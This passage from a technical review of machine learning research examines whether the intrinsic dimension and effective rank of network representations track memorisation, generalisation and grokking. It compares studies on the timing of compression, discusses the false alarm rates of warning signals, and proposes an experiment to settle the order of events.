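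Ma and colleagues (2018) partly avoid this problem by tracking the dimension within a single training run, where the labels stay the same. When some labels were wrong, the dimension rose late in training. Training time alone is unlikely to have caused this rise, because the dimension did not rise when the labels were clean.

If a photograph of a cat is labelled "truck", the network has to move that photograph's activations away from those of similar cats. Each wrong label needs its own shift, and unrelated shifts will tend to point in different directions. The rise in intrinsic dimension would then be a fairly direct effect of memorising individual examples.

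This is good evidence that dimension can reflect memorisation when regularisation is constant. It applies best to supervised classifiers with noisy labels. A network trained on clean labels can generalise badly without making such exceptions, for instance by relying on the background of a photograph instead of the animal. That shortcut might even take fewer dimensions than recognising the animal.

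### Where a higher dimension is better

The best-documented cases in which a higher dimension goes with better results are self-supervised image networks, which learn to produce similar outputs for altered versions of the same image. These networks can fail by compressing their outputs into too few directions, called dimensional collapse. In *RankMe*, Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2022) studied 110 self-supervised networks trained by five methods.

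During training, the networks have a few extra layers at the end, called a projector, which researchers normally remove afterwards. Garrido and colleagues used singular values to compute the effective rank of the projector's outputs for 25,600 images. They measured performance by training a linear classifier on the activations before the projector. Among networks trained by the same method, those with a higher effective rank tended to be more accurate, both on ImageNet and on datasets not used to train the networks.

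They also used the rank to choose training settings. For each of nine settings, including the learning rate and weight decay, they trained networks with several values and kept the one with the highest rank. In a test on the projector's outputs, the chosen networks' ImageNet accuracy averaged 0.3 percentage points below the best network's and was never more than 1.3 points below. In average accuracy on ten other datasets, the networks chosen by rank ranged from 1.7 points better to 3.0 points worse than those chosen by ImageNet accuracy, and most differences were small.

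Garrido and colleagues give a mathematical reason. A linear classifier cannot produce outputs of higher rank than its inputs allow, so a network with very low rank cannot support tasks with many classes. Once the rank exceeds the number of classes, this argument gives no reason to increase it further. High rank is therefore necessary for good results but not sufficient. On a dataset of car models, for example, the best network trained by one of the methods did not have the highest rank. Garrido and colleagues also advise against using rank to compare networks trained by different methods.

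Effective rank is a linear measure, so this result does not contradict Mordacq and colleagues' finding that self-supervised networks with a lower intrinsic dimension are more accurate.

The evidence from language models is harder to attribute to the choice of measure. In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) estimated intrinsic dimension with Gride, a method related to TwoNN. They studied five models with 6.5 to 8 billion parameters, all with 32 layers of width 4,096. For short passages from three collections of text, they took the last token's activation vector at every layer. In each model, the intrinsic dimension of these vectors rose to a peak in the middle layers.

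Models with a higher peak tended to be better at predicting the next token. Cheng and colleagues measured this by surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the token that follows. Surprisal had a rank correlation of −0.46 with the height of the peak (p = 0.09) and 0.65 with how late the peak began (p = 0.01), so an early peak was a better sign than a high one. Both correlations use 15 points, three from each of five models. Points from the same model are not independent, so the p-values probably overstate the evidence.

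A high peak in the middle layers is compatible with Brown and colleagues' finding that image classifiers with a higher peak dimension tended to be more accurate. Pythia, one of the five models, is harder to reconcile with a simple rule about the last layer, because the dimension rose in all its layers, including the last, as it learned to predict text. This does not refute a claim about networks that fit their training data equally well, since an untrained network has not fitted its data. But it shows that the last-layer dimension can rise while a model improves greatly.

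When Cheng and colleagues shuffled the words in the texts but kept the models' weights the same, the dimension stayed low in every layer. So the peak in dimension depends on the structure of the text. Around the peak, simple classifiers trained on each layer's activations reached nearly their best accuracy on tests of grammar and meaning, and on judging whether film reviews were positive and whether comments were toxic.

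Comparisons with brain activity show a similar pattern. Researchers can train a linear model to predict a person's brain responses to language from a layer's activations. In *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models* (2024), the accuracy of these predictions correlated with dimension across layers (r = 0.85). *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) extended the comparison to speech models and found that the best layer for prediction was usually within one layer of the peak in dimension. These comparisons are between layers of the same model and concern how well activations transfer to a different task, so they do not show that a model with a higher dimension will make fewer errors on new text.

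Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) found in *Sudden Drops in the Loss* that dimension rose during a particularly productive part of training. They trained BERT to fill in missing words, using three random starts, and applied TwoNN to the vector at the marker that opens each text, measuring distance by the angle between vectors. The dimension fell for most of training, and fell steeply just before some of the model's attention heads began to focus on grammatically related words.

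The dimension then rose abruptly until the model's grammar improved, after which it fell again. Chen and colleagues measured grammar by checking whether the model gave a higher probability to the correct sentence in pairs such as "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself". Both changes occurred during a rapid fall in loss between about steps 20,000 and 30,000.

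A rise in dimension went with overfitting on the emotion task, but in BERT's initial training it came just before a new ability. Stopping training at that rise would have ended it before the model learned much of its grammar. Chen and colleagues call this period a memorisation phase, but by this they mean that the model takes in information quickly, which led to better performance on new sentences.

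Chen and colleagues found that among 25 BERT models that differed only in their random seed, attention to grammatically related words did not correlate with grammatical ability. Yet when they suppressed this attention throughout training, accuracy on the sentence pairs after 300,000 steps was 62% instead of 75%. A property can therefore affect performance without correlating with it across random seeds, so the near-zero correlation in the fifty VGG-16 networks is weak evidence that dimension has no effect.

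The sign of the correlation may depend on how much information the last layer has to preserve. A classifier with ten fixed classes can discard everything that doesn't help to tell them apart. Discarding directions in activation space is riskier for a self-supervised network, which has to be useful for tasks that nobody has specified yet, and for a language model, which has to distinguish many thousands of possible next tokens.

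To test this, an experimenter could train a set of classifiers on CIFAR-10 with the same regularisation and select those with nearly equal accuracy but different last-layer dimensions. They would then freeze each network's weights and train a linear classifier on its last-layer activations to recognise the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. If the explanation is right, the networks with a higher dimension should do better on the new classes.

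## Whether the fall comes before, with or after grokking

If a fall in dimension helps to cause grokking, at least part of it must come before the network starts to improve on new data. A later fall could still be a sign or by-product of generalisation. Kazanskii and the spectral entropy study both reported that the fall came first. Brown and colleagues found that it happened at the same time as the rise in accuracy, and Truong found networks still compressing 10,000 steps or more after they had grokked.

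Some of this disagreement may come from definitions. Suppose test accuracy rises steadily from 0 to 100% between steps 10,000 and 12,000, while the dimension falls steadily from 20 to 5 between steps 10,000 and 14,000. If grokking means reaching 95% test accuracy, it happens at step 11,900. The fall starts 1,900 steps before that, is half complete 100 steps after it, and is 90% complete 1,700 steps after it. Researchers could therefore report that the dimension falls before, with or after grokking, depending on whether they date the fall by its start, its midpoint or the point where it is 90% complete.

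### Sixteen transformers on modular division

Brown and colleagues trained 16 transformers on division modulo 97, using different combinations of weight decay and the share of the division table used for training. Each network had two layers, four attention heads and a width of 128, and was trained for 40,000 steps with Adam at a constant learning rate of 0.001. Throughout training, they used TwoNN to estimate the intrinsic dimension of the last layer's activations on training and validation data.

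Training accuracy quickly reached 100% in every run. In the runs that grokked, the LLID dropped suddenly as validation accuracy rose. The lowest LLID in each run averaged 8.53 for runs that grokked and 16.16 for those that had not generalised by step 40,000. The LLID of the training data and the dimension after the first layer followed the same pattern.

The two averages are not evidence of when the fall happens, because each run's lowest value could have come at any step. They also compare networks that differ in weight decay and in the number of validation points, either of which can change the estimate. Both stay fixed within a single run, so the plots of individual runs are better evidence. But Brown and colleagues do not give a lag in steps, and a lead or lag of a few hundred steps would be hard to see on an axis that covers 40,000.

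### The spike before the fall

In some of the slower runs, the LLID rose before it fell. With 15% of the table used for training and a weight decay coefficient of 0.01, for example, the LLID spiked as the network began to grok, then dropped below its earlier plateau. Brown and colleagues suggest that the network was escaping from a local minimum, a set of weights that no small change can improve, and that weight decay helps it escape.

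The spike could also come from an overlap between the memorised table and the learned algorithm. Mehendale and Chopra tracked both in their transformers, using losses that Nanda and colleagues had designed to do this. The algorithm was half formed about 2,000 steps before test accuracy reached 95%, but the memorising components were half gone only about 1,000 steps before that point. In between, the activations probably carried much of both, and representing both could take more directions than representing either alone. Brown and colleagues' networks learned a different operation but may have gone through a similar overlap.

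The spike could also have been an ordinary oscillation. Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, found that the dimension of activations in similar transformers oscillated strongly during training, along with the loss and the accuracy. Repeating the slow runs with many seeds and aligning them at the grokking step would show whether a spike regularly comes just before the fall.

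### Modular addition

*Less is More* trained transformers of the same size on addition modulo 197, using seven training set sizes from 10% to 50% of the addition table, five seeds for each size, and a weight decay coefficient of 0.01 throughout. It measured the mean local dimension of the last layer on training data alone. In the runs that grokked, this dimension rose early, then dropped as validation accuracy began to rise. It stayed mostly flat with 10% or 15% of the table, where the networks did not grok within 60,000 steps.

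The researchers write in their abstract that the dimension predicts grokking, but in their results they say it drops as validation accuracy starts to rise. A drop at that point would still come before accuracy reached 95% or 99%, so it could give some warning that a network was about to generalise fully, but not that it was about to start generalising.

Weight decay was the same in all the runs, so it cannot explain why the dimension fell in some and not in others, but the size of the training set can. The networks that failed to grok were those with the two smallest training sets, so the outcome could have been predicted from the size alone, without measuring the dimension. A harder test would use a training set of between 15% and 20% of the data, at which some seeds might grok and others might not.

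For addition, the start of the rise in accuracy is also an ambiguous marker. Since a + b equals b + a, a network that ignores the order of the two numbers can answer a held-out sum whenever the reversed sum is in its training set. With 15% of the table used for training, this alone gives an accuracy of about 15%. Notsawo and colleagues found that validation accuracy on addition rose early to the share of the table used for training and stayed there until the network grokked.

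They estimated the dimension of every layer, on both training and validation data, in transformers that learned addition modulo 97 from 35% to 90% of the table. They trained two to five seeds for each training-set size. Their maximum likelihood estimate used each point's two nearest neighbours and had a correlation of 0.996 with TwoNN. The dimension grew at the very start of training, then fell with strong oscillations until it stabilised. Its link with the swings in loss and accuracy was clearest in the last layer.

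Notsawo and colleagues do not say whether this fall comes before, with or after grokking. The oscillations would make that difficult to determine, because the dimension can cross the same level several times. Large training sets also shorten the delay between fitting and generalising, which leaves less time to separate the fall from grokking. With half of the table, one network fitted its training data within 300 steps and generalised by about step 7,000.

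In *Topological Signatures of Grokking*, Tang, García-Redondo and colleagues (2026) measured the local dimension on test data. They trained two-layer transformers on 20%, 25% or 30% of the addition table modulo 113, 149 or 197, with five seeds for each combination. From saved checkpoints, they sampled 2,000 activation vectors after the second layer. For modulus 197, the mean local dimension rose to between 20 and 25 while the network memorised its training data, dropped sharply at the grokking step and settled near 5.

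Networks trained on 30% of the table generalised at around steps 15,000 to 20,000, and those trained on 20% at around steps 35,000 to 45,000. The timing of the drop in dimension shifted with generalisation, which is good evidence that the drop is tied to grokking and not just to the amount of training.

Tang and colleagues mainly studied loops. They used persistent homology, which links all points closer together than some distance, increases that distance, and records how long each loop lasts before it fills in. In the token embeddings, one long-lasting loop emerged as the networks grokked, as one would expect if the numbers lie around a circle.

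As a control, they shuffled some of the training labels. Transformers with up to 10% of their labels shuffled still grokked. With 20% or more, they did not generalise within 60,000 steps, and the correlations between the topological measures and test accuracy largely disappeared. Tang and colleagues do not report this control for the dimension, so their evidence on dimension comes only from networks that grokked.

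In the transformers, test accuracy changed about 1,000 steps before topology did, while in MLPs the two changed nearly simultaneously. Tang and colleagues infer that a transformer first learns to give the right answers and then reorganises its activations. With a checkpoint every 500 steps, though, the lag is only two checkpoints long. The lag is also in topology, not dimension. One of the measures used equals the length of the shortest tree that connects all the points, which can shrink as the points gather into clusters, whatever the dimension of the clusters.

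### The rank of the weights

The timing is known most precisely for weight matrices. Mehendale and Chopra saved checkpoints of their transformers every 250 steps. All 29 transformers that grokked had fitted their training data by step 250, but they did not reach 95% test accuracy until between steps 6,500 and 21,000. In this period, the effective rank of the matrix that feeds the fully connected block fell twice.

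The first fall came from weight decay and was unrelated to grokking. Weight decay shrank every weight by 0.1% at each step, so by step 4,000 only about 2% of each random starting weight remained. Random weights spread over all directions, so losing them lowered the effective rank to about 60% of its initial value. The early collapse in Kazanskii's unpenalised networks may have had the same cause.

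The second fall came with grokking. It started an average of 1,888 steps before test accuracy reached 95% and was steepest 905 steps after. About 63% of the fall came after the 95% mark. The later grokking came, the later the fall was steepest (correlation 0.99). Mehendale and Chopra defined the measure on half of the seeds, and the other half gave nearly the same lag between 95% accuracy and the steepest point, 850 steps.

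They emphasise that in 28 of the 29 networks the second fall started only after test accuracy had passed 10%. That is rather weak evidence, because they trained on 30% of the table, and a network that memorised those sums and ignored the order of the two numbers could get about 30% of the test sums right. The fall started at an average accuracy of 34%, not much above that level. The loss that tracks the Fourier algorithm is a better marker, and by that measure the algorithm was half formed at about the time the second fall began. So the fall in the rank of this matrix probably did not start the algorithm's formation, although it could have helped to complete it.

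The order is different for the number of directions needed to keep the network's outputs within 10%. For three of the four matrices that Mehendale and Chopra followed, this number was halfway through its fall 740 to 960 steps before test accuracy reached 95%. Test accuracy was about 60% at that point, so the fall came before grokking if the threshold is 95%, but would have come slightly after it with a threshold of 50%.

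In all 45 MLP runs across three tasks, effective rank fell only after grokking. On the main task, the lag averaged about 6,400 steps.

### How long compression continues

Truong studied when the effective rank of the embedding weights stops falling, using the MLPs with weights of fixed total size, trained on addition and multiplication modulo 59. Truong defined the grokking step as the first at which median test accuracy over six seeds reached 90%. Truong counted compression as finished at the first later step where the rank had completed 90% of its fall from its value at grokking to its final level.

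The median gap was 18,000 steps for addition and 17,000 for multiplication, about as long as the networks had taken to grok. At the grokking step, the effective rank was typically three to five times its final value, so a single measurement at that step can be badly misleading. For example, two groups of MLPs had effective ranks of 46 and 48 when they grokked but ended at about 42 and 12.

The length of the gap depends on how complete the fall must be to count as finished. On addition, the gap was 11,500 steps when the threshold was 80% complete and 24,750 when it was 95%. Raising the accuracy threshold from 90% to 99% mattered less, and gave a gap of 20,000 steps. A level that looks final can also be temporary. In the MLPs whose rank fell for a second time long after grokking, the rank dropped from a plateau near 22 to about 4. An experimenter who had stopped during the plateau would have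 dated the end of compression too early.

Truong looked for the end of compression only after the grokking step, so this method could not have detected compression that finished before it. The gap shows that compression continues long after grokking, but not how much of it happens before.

The differences were smaller in one-layer transformers. The effective rank of their embedding weights at grokking was typically 1.3 to 1.5 times its final value, although the median gap was longer, at about 27,000 steps. The length of the gap is uncertain because these networks grokked erratically. With the size of the weights fixed, only 16 of 21 runs reached 90% test accuracy.

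Truong also measured the share of compression that networks had completed by the grokking step:

share completed = (initial rank − rank at grokking) / (initial rank − final rank)

The share of the total fall in rank that had happened by grokking was 0.87 in a transformer without layer normalisation, 0.66 in an MLP, and 0.25 in the same transformer with layer normalisation added. If the rank started at 50 and ended at 10, it would be about 15 at grokking with a share of 0.87, and 40 with a share of 0.25. Adding layer normalisation could therefore move most of the fall from before grokking to after it.

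This comparison used few seeds and only 60,000 steps, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size. The cause is unknown. Truong suspected that layer normalisation delays compression by making the network insensitive to the length of the embedding vectors, and specified in advance what result would count against this explanation. Rescaling each embedding vector to a standard size, without the rest of layer normalisation, left the share at 0.90, which met that criterion.

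### Putting the results on one timeline

| Study | Quantity and layer | Data | Part of the fall | Grokking threshold | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues | TwoNN, last layer | Validation and training | Sudden drop, seen in plots | None stated | With the rise in accuracy |
| *Less is More* | Mean local dimension, last layer | Training | Start | None stated | As accuracy began to rise |
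| Tang and colleagues | Mean local dimension, last layer | Test | Sharp drop, seen in plots | None stated | At the grokking step |
| Notsawo and colleagues | Nearest-neighbour estimate, every layer | Training and validation | Whole course | 100% | Not dated against grokking |
| Mehendale and Chopra, transformers | Effective rank, weights feeding the fully connected block | Not needed | Start | 95% | 1,888 steps before |
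| The same networks | The same | Not needed | Steepest point | 95% | 905 steps after |
| The same networks | Directions needed to preserve outputs, three weight matrices | Test | Halfway | 95% | 740–960 steps before |
| Truong, MLPs | Effective rank, embedding weights | Not needed | 90% complete | 90% | 17,000–18,000 steps after |
| Truong, transformers | Effective rank, embedding weights | Not needed | 90% complete | 90% | About 27,000 steps after |

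Most of these results fit a sequence in which the fall starts while test accuracy is rising, is fastest near the end of the rise, and continues long afterwards. The lead of about 1,000 steps in the spectral entropy study fits too, because it is measured from a rapid drop to when accuracy reaches 99%, and accuracy may already have been rising at the time of the drop.

However, the precise dates in this sequence come from weights, while Brown and colleagues, *Less is More*, and Tang and colleagues measured activations and judged the timing from curves. Layer normalisation may also matter, since Tang and colleagues' transformers have it and Mehendale and Chopra's do not. Other properties of a network can change earlier than its rank. Truong cites work by Sivasankar in which a measure of Fourier structure reached its final level about 1,700 steps before grokking.

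None of the studies that used TwoNN or a related estimator found a clear fall in the dimension of activations before accuracy began to rise. This counts against the idea that such a fall triggers generalisation, but the fall could still contribute during the transition, when the dimension is falling and accuracy is still well below 100%.

### What a warning signal would have to show

Anyone with labelled held-out data can measure test accuracy directly, so a signal that changes only when test accuracy does gives them no warning. A useful signal must appear before test accuracy rises and must rarely appear in networks that will not grok.

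A signal can easily come long before grokking without predicting it. In the transformers of the spectral entropy study, an alarm set to go off at step 500 of every run would have come almost 14,000 steps before grokking on average, but it would also have gone off in every network that never grokked.

Real measures can fail in a similar way. Mehendale and Chopra measured how closely the weights of each unit follow a single wave, as they should once a network has learned the Fourier algorithm. This measure rose before grokking in nearly every transformer that grokked, but it also rose in all seven that never did and in all five MLPs trained on random labels. Effective rank did not distinguish the successful transformers beforehand, because until they grokked they used about as many directions as one that never did.

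*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) reports forecasts made under rules fixed in advance. One spectral measure that needed no labels had a lead of 34,200 steps in validation, but it failed the confirmatory test because it raised false alarms. On networks learning MNIST, a forecaster that combined several measures had a median lead of 10,400 steps on new seeds, about 60% of the delay, with no false alarms of the kind the test counted. But when the experimenters held the size of the weights fixed, the median lead dropped to zero, because the forecaster had relied on that size to avoid false alarms.

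On algorithmic tasks, no forecaster could keep false alarms down to 5% when the test included networks that had built the relevant structure but could not generalise. These networks showed stronger signs of progress than successful networks did before generalising. The last-layer dimension might have the same weakness, since Truong and colleagues' MLP compressed its activations heavily but never generalised.

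The number of networks that do not grok limits how well a test can measure an alarm's false alarm rate. *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026) evaluates an alarm on five networks that grok and twelve that do not. It reports lead times together with false alarm rates, because a lower threshold makes alarms earlier but more often false. Even no false alarms on twelve networks would be modest evidence, since an alarm with a 22% false alarm rate would have about a 5% chance of achieving that. Ruling out a false alarm rate above 5% with the same confidence would take 59 networks that do not grok, with no false alarms.

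The number of apparent false alarms also depends on when the experimenter stops training. Notsawo and colleagues counted a run as a failure if it had not generalised 1,000 steps after the usual time for its training set size. Power and colleagues' slowest network took almost a million steps to generalise, so some runs that look like false alarms might have generalised with more training.

*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) reports a more convincing lead over grokking, in a measure of how much the outcome of training steps depends on their order. This measure spiked before grokking at all five learning rates on SCAN, a task of turning commands into sequences of actions, and at all six on a task about nested brackets. Over eleven SCAN runs, a curve fitted to the time of the spike accounted for 99% of the variation in the grokking step. The lead is unlikely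 to be a coincidence, because it persisted when the learning rate changed the grokking delay. Measuring how often the spike is a false alarm would require networks that fail to grok.

The studies of last-layer dimension do not state a rule for when a fall counts as an alarm, so no false alarm rate can be measured. Such a rule could use only measurements available when the alarm is raised. Mehendale and Chopra dated the fall in rank by smoothing the curve with later checkpoints, which is fine in retrospect but impossible when forecasting.

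### When generalisation collapses again

In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, Prakash and Martin (2026) trained networks for far longer than usual after they had grokked. One was a three-layer MLP trained on 1,000 MNIST digits without weight decay. Its test accuracy peaked after about a million steps and then fell to around 50%, while its training accuracy stayed perfect. A transformer that had learned modular addition also stopped generalising. Prakash and Martin call this anti-grokking. Unlike the return to memorisation that Varma and colleagues produced, it happened without any change to the training set.

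Weight decay made the collapse in the MLP much milder. In an earlier version of the work, *Grokking and Generalization Collapse* (2025), the test accuracy of a network with weight decay dipped slightly and then levelled off.

Several measures that had tracked the MLP through grokking did not clearly indicate the collapse. For example, the share of inactive units rose as the network learned to generalise and kept rising as it stopped generalising. The share was about the same at peak test accuracy as at the worst point of the collapse, so its value alone could not distinguish the two.

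The dimension of activations might be just as ambiguous. Prakash and Martin found that a few abnormally strong directions appeared in the weight matrices during the collapse. If those directions also dominated the activations, the participation ratio would fall as test accuracy got worse. This is only a prediction, because they did not measure the dimension of activations. Brown and colleagues stopped at 40,000 steps, and neither *Less is More* nor Tang and colleagues show more than 60,000, so none of these studies could have detected a collapse after a million steps.

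A fall in dimension at the time of grokking therefore does not guarantee that a network will keep generalising. If the dimension stayed low while generalisation collapsed, a low dimension would not even be a reliable sign that the network still generalises.

### An experiment to settle the order

One experiment could settle the order by measuring every quantity in the same networks. It would use 120 small transformers, all with the same weight decay and the same amount of training data. That amount would be set so that about half of them grok within 60,000 steps. Modular division would be a better task than addition, because swapping the two numbers changes the answer. Half of the networks would have layer normalisation.

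The experimenter would save the weights every 50 steps and make all the measurements afterwards. With 400,000 parameters per network, the saved weights for all 120 networks would take up about 230 gigabytes. Tang and colleagues needed 8 to 10 minutes to train a similar network for 60,000 steps on a laptop's graphics processor, so training all 120 would take less than a day.

At each checkpoint, TwoNN and the participation ratio would be computed from the last-layer vectors at the equals sign, using the same 2,000 training and 2,000 test examples. Repeating the estimate with more distant neighbours would help to distinguish a change in dimension from a tightening of clusters. Measuring the effective rank of the weights would make the results easier to compare with those of Truong and of Mehendale and Chopra.

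To measure generalisation, the experimenter should record test accuracy and also the average gap, on test examples, between the right answer's score and the highest score of any wrong answer. A prediction becomes correct only when the right answer's score exceeds all the others, so a network can improve for some time before its accuracy rises.

The experimenter would then find the steps at which each curve had completed 10%, 50% and 90% of its change from the memorisation plateau to the level after grokking. The plateau should start only after weight decay has removed most of the random starting weights, so that their disappearance doesn't count as part of the fall. The experimenter would then compare matching points, such as the halfway points of the dimension and the score gap. If the lag varies between networks by about 500 steps, as it did for Mehendale and Chopra, the average lag over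 60 networks that grok would have a standard error of about 65 steps. The 60 or so that do not grok would be enough to test whether the false alarm rate is below 5%.

If the score gap reaches its halfway point before the dimension begins to fall, the fall cannot have triggered generalisation in these networks. If the dimension consistently starts to fall before the score gap starts to grow, and does not fall in networks that fail to grok, the fall would be a warning signal of grokking and could still be a cause. Testing whether it is a cause would require an intervention that changes the dimension without changing the size of the scores.
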